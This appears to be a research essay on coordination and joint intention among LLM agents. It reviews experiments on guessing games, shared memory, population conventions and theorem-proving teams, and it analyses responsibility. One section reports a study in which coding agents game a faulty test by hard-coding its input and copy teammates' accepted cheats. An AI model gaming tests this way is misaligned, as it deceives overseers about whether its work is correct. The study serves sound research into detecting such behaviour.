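Short games can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compares each score with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves the round's total but removes any lasting roles. The other rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which breaks most links between consecutive rounds. A group passes at the 5 percent level if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled scores are as high as its own.

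### What the prompts changed

Thirty-seven percent of the plain groups, 44 percent of the persona groups and 18 percent of the theory-of-mind groups passed the test for emergence capacity. I₃ was clearly positive for the theory-of-mind groups and close to zero for the others. G₃ was close to zero for the theory-of-mind groups, so pairs of agents accounted for nearly all of the information measured by I₃. Riedl concludes that the agents in these groups had converged on a similar way of responding to the group's feedback.

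Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently than agents without them, and the theory-of-mind prompt increased these differences. The choice of characters in a group and their diversity had no detectable effect. Some agents also wrote about their partners. One wrote that clever companions would "flank me with 8 and 10" while it chose the number in between.

Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a mere aggregate into an integrated group. But the theory-of-mind prompt tells agents to play complementary roles, so their greater differentiation partly shows that they followed instructions. No group received this instruction without personas, so the effects of the instruction and the personas are hard to separate. All three prompts also prescribe the midpoint strategy, which encourages agents to move together. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information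 Networks* (2026) uses a similar game, but its prompt leaves the strategy open and tells agents that the others are adapting too.

The prompts made no significant difference to how often the GPT-4.1 groups succeeded. Riedl also ran 100 groups of each of four other models with each prompt:

| Success rate | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
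| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With three of the four models, groups did worse with the theory-of-mind prompt than with personas alone, though some of these differences could be due to chance. Qwen3 often got stuck in endless reasoning. An agent might get feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then keep rereading the instructions instead of concluding that the others had changed their numbers. Riedl had to add an instruction telling the agent to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

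The groups may have become more integrated even though success rates were equal, since a group can act as one and still perform badly. But without a difference in success rates, the most obvious evidence that the integration accomplished anything is missing. Synergy and redundancy predicted success together (p = 0.014) but not separately. The estimated gain in success from the theory-of-mind prompt through synergy was only 3.4 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

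### What the pooled test rests on

Only about 3.5 percent of the groups passed the practical criterion at the 5 percent level, less than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled the groups, the result was significant for every prompt, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶.

The pooled test is Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the individual p-values:

X² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their geometric mean is about 0.37. For 200 groups to reach a pooled value of 10⁻¹⁶, the geometric mean has to fall to about 0.18. Since so few groups had p-values below 0.05, either a great many had moderately low values such as 0.1 or 0.2, or a few had values of exactly zero. A shuffle test produces a zero when no shuffled score matches the real one, and a single zero makes X² infinite unless the calculation corrects for it.

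The pooled test is therefore evidence that the groups as a whole differ slightly from shuffled data, but it does not show that any particular group is coordinated. Any feature that all the groups share and that shuffling destroys could produce the same result, and at least two features besides coordination fit that description.

One is the habits of individual agents. Suppose two agents never affect each other, but each tends to stay above or below its share for several rounds at a time. Each agent's present guess then predicts its own next guess. The decomposition counts this as partly synergistic, for the same reason that it gave synergy for two robots that each saw a different lane. Riedl's main text describes a shuffle that would guard against this, because it preserves each agent's own sequence but breaks its alignment with the others. But the appendix describes moving blocks of rounds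 for all agents together, which destroys the habits as well.

Shared feedback can also make the practical criterion positive when agents ignore one another. Suppose each of nine agents guesses above its share with probability 0.6 after "too low" and 0.4 after "too high", always missing its share by the same amount. Because all nine react to the same message, whether the total is too high now gives about 0.16 bits about whether it will be too high next time. One agent's guess gives about 0.016 bits about the next total, and nine of these add up to 0.14, which is less than the 0.16 bits from the current total.

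Riedl tries to remove such effects by subtracting either linear trends or the behaviour of simulated agents that mechanically choose midpoints. The two corrections gave opposite results when Riedl sorted guesses into three bins instead of two. After the first, the plain and persona groups passed the emergence-capacity test and the theory-of-mind groups failed (p = 0.99). After the second, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second correction stricter and gives it more weight, but it corrects for only one way of following feedback.

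### How people play the game

People tend to coordinate differently from language models. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 17 people with groups of language models from 2024 and 2025. In half of the games, players also learned how far the total was from the target. When the total was 10 too high, people typically lowered it by about 8 and models by about 14, so the models overshot and their total swung back and forth.

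In groups of ten or more, 19 percent of people kept the same number throughout a game of this kind, but no model ever did. Keeping the same number helps because fewer players are then changing the total, so those who are can learn more from the feedback. People also got faster over successive games, while the models improved little or not at all.

Groups that combined different models also failed to divide the work. In games with numerical feedback and at least four players, these mixed groups used up all 15 rounds every time. Identical training is therefore not the only reason for the failure, since different models may share the same tendency to react to every message.

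### What newer models do

More recent studies focus on zero-shot coordination, cooperating with an independently developed partner without practising together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. A correct answer adds 10 to the pair's payoff and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which subtracts 5, or switch a light on or off with no deduction. The light is useful only if both players know what it means. With a stranger, the best choice is to remove the wall, for a total payoff of 5.

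Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so two copies of it did well together. It failed when paired with GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean a dog. Each model had described its own code as the natural one. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 percent of games, down from 75 percent. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to tell which animal was there.

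Greater capability did not reliably help in this game. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. *Theory of Scene* (2026) also finds that identical agents acting at the same moment without communicating fail both to divide up targets and to choose the same one. They did better when they reasoned from the scene they shared than when they tried to predict one another, which may help explain why Riedl's instruction to think about others helped so little.

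The newest models do much better when they can write and test a program that will play for them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and two other models write programs for cooperative games, then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with their training partner and −30 with a partner from another run. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 with a partner from the same run and 218 with one from another run. Programs also worked with those written by models from other families, and some took complementary roles or formed conventions during play.

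Recall of known solutions probably doesn't explain the agents' success, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens. Similarity between agents is harder to rule out, because two runs of one model may write compatible programs simply by sharing preferences. Success across model families makes this less likely, but those models also received the same task description, which told them to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

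These results show that oscillation and incompatible codes are not permanent limits of language models, but they do not show how the newest models would score on Riedl's measures, because the tasks differ and a finished program, not the model, makes each move.

### A notebook that turns out to be shared

Unlike Riedl's agents, those studied by Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* were not told that they belonged to a group. Four copies of a model each received a short arithmetic task and access to a store for saving intermediate results. All four used the same store, but the prompt described it as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

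Two of the four agents each had half of a problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, the other had to add up the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, though neither could see the other's number. Both checked the shared store, found it empty, and saved their own sums (34 and 39). They then checked again, found each other's sums, and submitted 1,326.

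The table counts the runs in which at least one of these two agents saved something, any of the four read another's entry, and both halves of the pair gave the right answer:

| Model | Valid runs | Saved a result | Read another's entry | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
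| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and found a broadly similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5 again read another agent's entry in every run, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 4 of 50. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 28 percentage points lower than in the original experiment. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's runs were unusable because its replies were badly formatted.

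The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. In 493 of the 501 runs where an agent listed the store's contents and saw someone else's entry, the agent went on to read it. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the needed values into the store in advance, all four models they tested found and used them, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose paired agents had saved nothing in the 100 runs counted in the table.

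Agents also had to look in the store at the right time. Every prompt in the main study told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that instruction, a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry in only 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50, in both versions of the experiment. The agents still looked once at the start, when the store was empty, but almost never after their partner had saved its result.

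When each agent secretly had a private store instead of the shared one, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 49 of 50 to none in the original system and from 47 to none in the rebuilt one. The shared store had therefore supplied the missing numbers. Similar training could not have supplied them, because neither agent could calculate its partner's half.

Abrahamsson and colleagues nevertheless do not infer that the agents intended to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results just as often in a private store, which is consistent with keeping notes for themselves. The researchers also searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had half a problem and had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another party, and 20 of those did so before they had seen any entry by another agent. None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents mentioned one. Most agents seemed to be looking up a variable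 that their task had named.

Some apparent cooperation was accidental. In a version with different wording, GPT-5 nano agents read other agents' entries in 17 of 50 runs. In 15 of those runs, the agents were only trying to read back their own entries, which they had saved under common names such as "temp" and another agent had since overwritten.

The equal rates of saving are limited evidence against an intention, because the prompts were identical and the store began empty. An agent that hoped someone would read its result would therefore also have saved it equally often in both conditions. An experimenter could test for such an intention by telling some agents that the store is private and others that colleagues can read it. The agents solved problems that neither could solve alone, but most showed no sign of representing a partner. That is not enough for a joint intention on Bratman's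 account, and it falls even further short of what the logical theories require, which includes mutual belief.

### Partners who meet in the middle

Two agents can also end up with similar choices without responding much to each other. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had agents search for food at nine locations. Locations further out offered more food but a higher risk of attack by a predator. The agents played first alone and then in pairs. In the paired rounds, each agent predicted its partner's choice before making its own, and the pair went to the midpoint of the two choices. All 800 agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, with personas that made them cautious, neutral or bold. The researchers compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

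Both people and agents moved towards their partners. The bolder person in a pair moved 0.54 of a step and the more cautious one 0.34. Among agents, the cautious one moved more, at 0.67 of a step compared with 0.36 for the bold one.

People and agents differed more in process than in result. For every step of distance between partners, a person moved about 0.37 of a step closer in the next round and an agent only 0.08. When a partner had just moved one step closer, people also tended to move about 0.15 of a step towards them. For agents the figure was 0.016, which was not distinguishable from zero.

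Partners in this task also share every reward and every attack, so two agents could grow more alike by learning from the same events. These shared events probably don't explain all of the convergence. For 53 percent of agents, the model that best fitted their choices gave some weight to the partner's expected choice, compared with 68 percent of people. But that weight can be negative, and for 42 percent of agents the estimate was zero or below. An agent might also settle on a compromise early and stay there. Pairing agents with a recording of another agent's choices would show how much of the convergence depends on a partner that responds.

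After each round, both partners divided the credit for food or the blame for an attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, people took 0.08 more credit than blame, and agents took 0.03 more. People and agents both took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. In people this effect was stronger after an attack than after a success, and in agents it was weaker. A cautious person took 0.30 of the blame and 0.47 of the credit, while a cautious agent took 0.43 of each.

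The agents' answers about their share of responsibility may contain little information, because they chose an even split 74 percent of the time. People who gave more weight to their partners were also less biased in their own favour. In agents this link was weaker, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners were. An agent's stated share of responsibility is therefore a poor guide to how much it adjusted to its partner. The study used a single model from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

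### Deciding together with partial information

None of the agents in these experiments could talk to each other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested agents that could. Each saw only part of a problem, and the group had up to six rounds of conversation to reach one decision. In 120 of the 180 tasks, two agents planned a menu from information about ingredients and guests' tastes. This information consisted of numbers in half of these tasks and included written descriptions in the other half. In the remaining 60, a leader and two workers divided up jobs. The table compares each team with a single agent that had all the team's information, as a percentage of the best possible score:

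| Model | Menu, numbers: team / single | Menu, descriptions: team / single | Dividing jobs: team / single |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 / 97 | 56 / 91 | 80 / 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 53 / 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92 / 96 | 65 / 76 | 60 / 59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 / 95 | 28 / 85 | 50 / 41 |

A single GPT-4.1 mini agent with all the information can plan a menu from numbers almost perfectly, so the model's teams must be losing points while exchanging information. GPT-5.1's teams did poorly with written descriptions because 40 percent of their decisions were invalid and scored zero, while their valid menus averaged about 93 percent of the best possible score. Conversation sometimes helped. GPT-4.1 mini's teams beat the single agent at dividing jobs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that conversation gives agents a chance to catch errors.

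All the models date from 2025, and the researchers switched off their built-in reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence of current models' limits. The benchmark also gives every member the same goal and reward from the start. It measures how well agents pool information to reach a goal, not whether they really share that goal. An agent that helped its partner only because the prompt described a conversation would score the same as one that did share it.

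### When similar models only look coordinated

Two copies of one model may choose the same action without either taking the other into account. To measure this, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One version of the task gave no reason to match anyone. Another rewarded pairs for giving the same answer, and a third rewarded them for giving different ones. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of a model, agreed:

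| | No reason to match | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Average of 16 models | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Most of the models' agreement in the middle column was already there when they had no reason to agree, so that column alone would make them look like far better coordinators than people. The reward for agreeing added 14 percentage points for the models and 17 for people. Gemma 3's answers hardly depended on whether agreement was good or bad, although its score in the middle column was almost perfect. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less when it was trying to agree.

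Other models responded to the incentive. They named the number 1 in 5.8 percent of answers when nothing depended on matching, and in 78.8 percent when they had to match a partner's answer. They seemed to be choosing the answer a partner would also find obvious. Telling models that they were playing against an identical copy had little effect.

Mixing models reduces coincidental agreement but does not eliminate it. Pairs of models, most of which combined two different models, still agreed 36 percent of the time when they had no reason to match, far above the human rate. A mixed team therefore needs its own baseline for this kind of agreement.

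The studies differ in which alternative explanations they can exclude:

| Study | Similar training | Common prompt | Common signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl | No, each group uses one model | No, members get the same instructions | Partly, through simulated midpoint players |
| Abrahamsson and colleagues | Partly, it cannot supply the missing number but may supply matching habits | No, the tasks suggest names for the entries | Yes, through the private store |
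| Okada and colleagues | No, all agents use one model | Partly, personas differ | Partly, by fitting a model that learns only from outcomes |
| Ballestero and colleagues | Yes, through the version with no reason to match | Yes, through the same version | There is no signal |

Ballestero and colleagues have the best control, but their agents make one choice and never interact. In an equivalent control for Riedl's game, ten agents with the same model and prompt would each play a separate game and receive the feedback recorded from one real group. They would share their training, instructions and feedback, but no agent's guess would affect the feedback the others received. An experimenter could then apply Riedl's measures to the ten as if they were a group. Only the amount by which real groups exceeded the separate agents' score would be evidence of mutual adjustment.

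Agents can adjust to one another without sharing a goal. Ten thermostats in one room do so through the temperature, although each only regulates its own heater. As a further test, an experimenter could tell nine of the agents, partway through a game, that the tenth is about to raise its guess by 9. If they are aiming at the group's total, some of them should lower their guesses at once. Agents that only follow feedback would wait for the next "too high". The experimenter could then reward each agent for its own guess instead of the total, and check that the compensation stops. Repeating both tests with models from different developers, and with instructions written independently by several people, would show whether the result holds without common training and a common prompt.

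## Large populations and working teams of agents

Over many encounters, a population of hundreds of agents might develop a tendency that no test of a single agent would reveal. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli looked for such a tendency in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), which was published in *Science Advances* in 2025.

### A preference that builds up in a crowd

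In the naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population and asks each for a letter from a short list. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. An agent remembers its last five encounters, but its prompt does not mention a population, and it earns points only for matching its current partner. Ashery and colleagues ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models, all released in 2023 or 2024.

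Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter, and they did so within 15 rounds for every model except the oldest. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly.

The letters are worth the same, and the researchers shuffled the list for every choice, so populations should settle on each letter equally often. They settled on some far more often than others. When the list was the whole alphabet, populations settled on A because agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start. To look for a bias that individuals lack, the researchers cut the list to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from an even split, but populations of Llama 3.1 agents still favoured M.

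The bias first appears at the third encounter. Agents almost always keep a letter that has just matched and switch after a mismatch. An agent that played M, met Q, switched to Q and then met M goes back to M 84.8 percent of the time, but an agent with the same history with the letters reversed goes back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the probability of choosing M at this encounter is 56.3 percent. From then on, M produces more matches than Q, so more agents keep it.

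A population can therefore have a bias that its members do not show when each makes its first choice alone. The bias still comes from the members, because they respond unevenly to certain histories of play. An experimenter could discover this by giving one agent an invented history, while a population produces such histories through ordinary play. A developer who checks only an agent's first choice will miss the bias, and Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must also test alignment at the group level.

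They then tested how easily a committed minority could change a population's letter. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and introduced committed agents that always played the other. In an earlier experiment with people, a minority of about 25 percent was enough to overturn a convention. With language models, the threshold ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. The 2 percent was a single agent in a population of 48. Populations of Llama 3.1 switched from Q to M without any committed agents.

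A population need not have a goal to switch from Q to M. Ashery and colleagues explain the switch by how individual agents behave: those that remember only M rarely try anything else, while those that remember only Q sometimes do. An agent with a goal would find another way to reach M if one failed, but the naming game gives a population only one way, so nobody can check whether it would do the same. Agents may not even need a reason to agree. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes a population that converged on one of two meaningless options with no reward for doing so.

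### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade by exploiting flaws in the grading. Unlike a preference for one letter, this habit is harmful. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer only for that input.

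When working alone, 7 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence, given only to the teams, stating that any code that passes the visible tests counts as accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents that did not read it, and had an empty record of teammates' work, cheated in 4 of 68, so being in a team seems to have had little to do with the higher rate.

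Teammates' work mattered a great deal once there was some. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. To make sure that the cheat was the cause, Vaid also planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
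| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow the pattern. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents may copy a cheat they see in the record because it was accepted or because it shows them how to cheat, and there is evidence for both. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent, so approval matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. They had learned how to pass the test, even though the record showed that the method had failed review.

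The habit of cheating lasted only as long as the agent's own conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code without labels. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds when the planted honest agents posted no warnings, but reached only 12 percent when they did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

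The last comparison is weaker evidence of contagion than the planted records, because the planted cheaters were the only cheating neighbours assigned to agents. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. Whether one cheat spreads evidently also depends a lot on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated, although their networks also contained a planted cheater.

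### Why a shared habit is not a shared intention

Almost every member of a team may break the same rule without any of them intending that they break it together. Each of Vaid's agents submits its own code and passes or fails on its own. It would lose nothing if its teammates stopped cheating, so it has no reason to help them cheat or to fit its plans to theirs. An agent can copy a teammate's code without Bratman's interlocking intentions or Gilbert's joint commitment.

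In many of the experiments, the teammate was only a file of code from an earlier run, and an agent cannot share an intention with a file, even if it picks up a habit from one.

The effects of chat messages are also evidence against a joint plan. When a cheater endorsed its cheat in the team chat, the closest thing to an invitation in these experiments, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. Agents therefore responded to what teammates wrote, but an invitation made them no more likely to cheat than seeing working code alone. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite them.

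A cheat that requires two agents would be a better test of joint intention. Suppose one agent has to alter the expected answer while another persuades a reviewer that the change is legitimate. If the first finds the test file locked and tells its partner to stop, as the logic of joint persistent goals requires, the two have something closer to a joint intention. If they only shared a bad habit, each would try its half without alerting the other.

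### Teams with a theorem to prove

Working teams differ from these populations because people give them a common task. Two companies have described teams of agents that translated long mathematical proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's teams twice formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of agents at the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

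| | Fermat, first run | Simple groups | Fermat, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| How the work was divided | Agents split statements into smaller ones | Milestones and smaller tasks | A lead agent assigned parts to helpers |
| What held the overall goal | A shared graph of statements | A blueprint of the proof | A list of statements, a database and a code repository |
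| What people did during the run | Set occasional priorities | Directed the agents | No steering |

Anthropic reports that the first Fermat team initially failed because its agents lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent could use the graph to find which unproved statements were ready, so it did not need to remember the whole plan or discuss it with anyone. Nor did it need to trust the other agents much. In an excerpt from the agents' reasoning that Anthropic published, an agent works out whether a statement already on the platform is true before relying on it.

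People had little mathematical input in this run beyond choosing the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, sometimes sent remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second run, which used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's guidance. The agents received statements of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, along with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run. One agent was the lead, told to split up the problem, and the other 999 were helpers, told to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in the database, and submitted proofs to the repository, where a grader checked them. Nobody steered the team during the run, but the milestones already contained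 much of a plan.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives people a larger role, stating that engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents". Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, credits Axiom's software with dividing the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues refer to the blueprint "we gave the agents" at the start. Both accounts of the planning may be right, if the software drafted the plan and the staff then adopted it.

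Parts of the plan had to change. The work exposed 34 notable departures from the published proof, the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu, the repair came out of a collaboration with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. An agent that intends to do something finds another way when its first plan fails. If people had to help find that way, at least some of the intention to finish the proof was theirs.

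### One agent from outside, many inside

To an outsider, each of these teams looks like a single mathematician. Someone supplies a theorem and receives a proof, and can predict what the team will do well by assuming that "it" is trying to prove the theorem. The second Fermat team also had a clear boundary, because each agent's sandbox connected to the outside only through a gateway, and the agents shared their work through the database and the repository.

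Very different arrangements inside that boundary could produce the same proof. Perhaps only the lead was trying to prove the theorem, and the helpers returned lemmas on request, as a calculator returns sums. The team would then resemble the load-carrying robots in *ACLM*, a single decision-maker with many bodies. Or perhaps the helpers were also trying to prove the theorem and proved their lemmas for that purpose, which would be much closer to joint agency.

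Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the first arrangement. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a prompt and getting back a result. They have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A lead with 999 helpers may succeed partly because the agents don't have to form the kind of relationship that theories of joint agency describe.

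A hierarchical team can still have joint agency. Builders who follow a foreman's instructions can be building a house together. Grosz and Hunsberger's theory allows a group to assign steps to particular members, and *Five elements of group agency* requires members to follow the guidance of a spokesperson or a constructed group voice. Joint agency depends on how the helpers relate to the team's goal. Suppose a helper discovers that a new route to the theorem has made its lemma unnecessary. A helper committed only to its assignment will finish the lemma, while one committed to the theorem will tell the lead and look for something more useful to do. The helpers' instructions are compatible with either response, but the team's database and repository might record which one occurred.

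Whether the team is a group agent is a separate question, and a powerful lead makes it harder to answer. A group can escape the discursive dilemma by giving one member all the votes, but its judgements are then just that member's, and there is little reason to ascribe a mind to the group. The graph in the first Fermat run is a more promising basis for group agency, because no agent had to hold the whole plan, yet every agent's choice of what to do next depended on it. Still, a list of unfinished tasks only represents what remains to be done, and something else has to make the team act on it.

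An experimenter could find out how much depends on the lead by replacing it halfway through with a new copy that has access only to the team's records. If the work continues along the same lines, the goal belongs more to the team's roles and records than to any one agent, as when a company keeps its strategy after its director leaves. If the helpers' work diverges or the new lead starts over, the team's unity depended mostly on the old lead.

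Some of the unity may also have come from outside the agents. During the second run, the program that ran the agents sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left, each encouraging it to keep going. If the lead would have stopped without them, the persistence that Levesque and colleagues look for in a committed agent came as much from the reminders as from the team.

### What one successful run leaves open

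The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the Prove2Me platform "the only variable" between the first Fermat team's failure and its later success, but the successful attempt also came after the failed ones and reused some of their work. That reused work makes up about 7 percent of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof. The researchers may also have learned from the failures. To isolate the platform's effect, they would have had to start several teams from the same point, some with Prove2Me and some without.

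The second run does not show whether the platform helped the first. It succeeded without the platform, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. But it also had a newer model, far more agents, a list of milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Any of these could have made up for the missing platform.

The proofs are correct, but their correctness doesn't show how the teams were organised. Lean would accept the same code from one agent, from a thousand committed partners or from a thousand agents that used one another only as sources of information. Mathematics also suits loosely connected workers. Once a lemma has an exact statement, one agent can prove it while another uses it, and neither has to know what the other is trying to do.

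We would learn more from repeated runs that differ in one respect than from a larger success. For example, Anthropic could leave out the reminders or give each helper a private copy of the database, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did with their shared store. It could also hide the final theorem from the helpers while giving them the same milestones. If the helpers still choose their tasks, report problems and abandon useless lemmas as before, then their knowledge of the common goal made no difference to how they worked.

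## Tracing a collective outcome to particular agents

Lean checks every line of a formal proof, so a false lemma from one agent in a thousand cannot end up in the result. Most teams of agents have no such check. When a team without one fails, its developers may have to work out which agent went wrong using only a log of several hundred messages. The agents' own opinions are of little help, since those in Okada and colleagues' study usually split the blame evenly. The developers also need to decide what it means for one agent to cause something that several agents produced.

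### When no single agent made the difference

Most people, and most courts, begin by asking whether the outcome would have happened without the agent. Suppose eleven AI agents vote unanimously to install an update, and the update wipes a database. If any one agent had voted no, the update would still have passed ten to one. By this test, no single agent's vote caused the loss, even though the loss resulted entirely from their votes.

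The test also fails when many agents each contribute a little. If 1,000 agents each send one request to a server that crashes at 601 requests, the server would still have crashed if any one of them had not sent its request.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a measure that handles such cases. It starts from Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, which uses a model much like a causal game but without utilities. An agent's choice is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some contingency, meaning some change to other parts of the situation. For example, if five of the other ten agents had voted no, the eleventh agent's vote would have decided the outcome.

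The definition restricts which contingencies count. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but it did not cause the break. Halpern and Pearl exclude Billy's throw by requiring that the outcome still occur under the contingency when events on the path from the supposed cause to the outcome are kept as they actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

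A causal model can identify which throw broke the bottle only if it records whose rock hit. In a simpler model with only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes. A log has the same defect if it shows that two agents each submitted a faulty patch but not whose patch the system installed.

Chockler and Halpern then define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 vote, five other agents must switch before one vote is decisive, so k = 5 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, every member of the majority is already decisive, so k = 0 and each of the six has degree 1. The five who voted no have degree 0. For the server, 399 other agents would have to hold back, which gives each agent 1/400.

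These numbers measure how near each agent was to being able to change the result, and several agents can be equally near. They are not shares of a whole, and add up to 6 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one.

### What an agent could have foreseen

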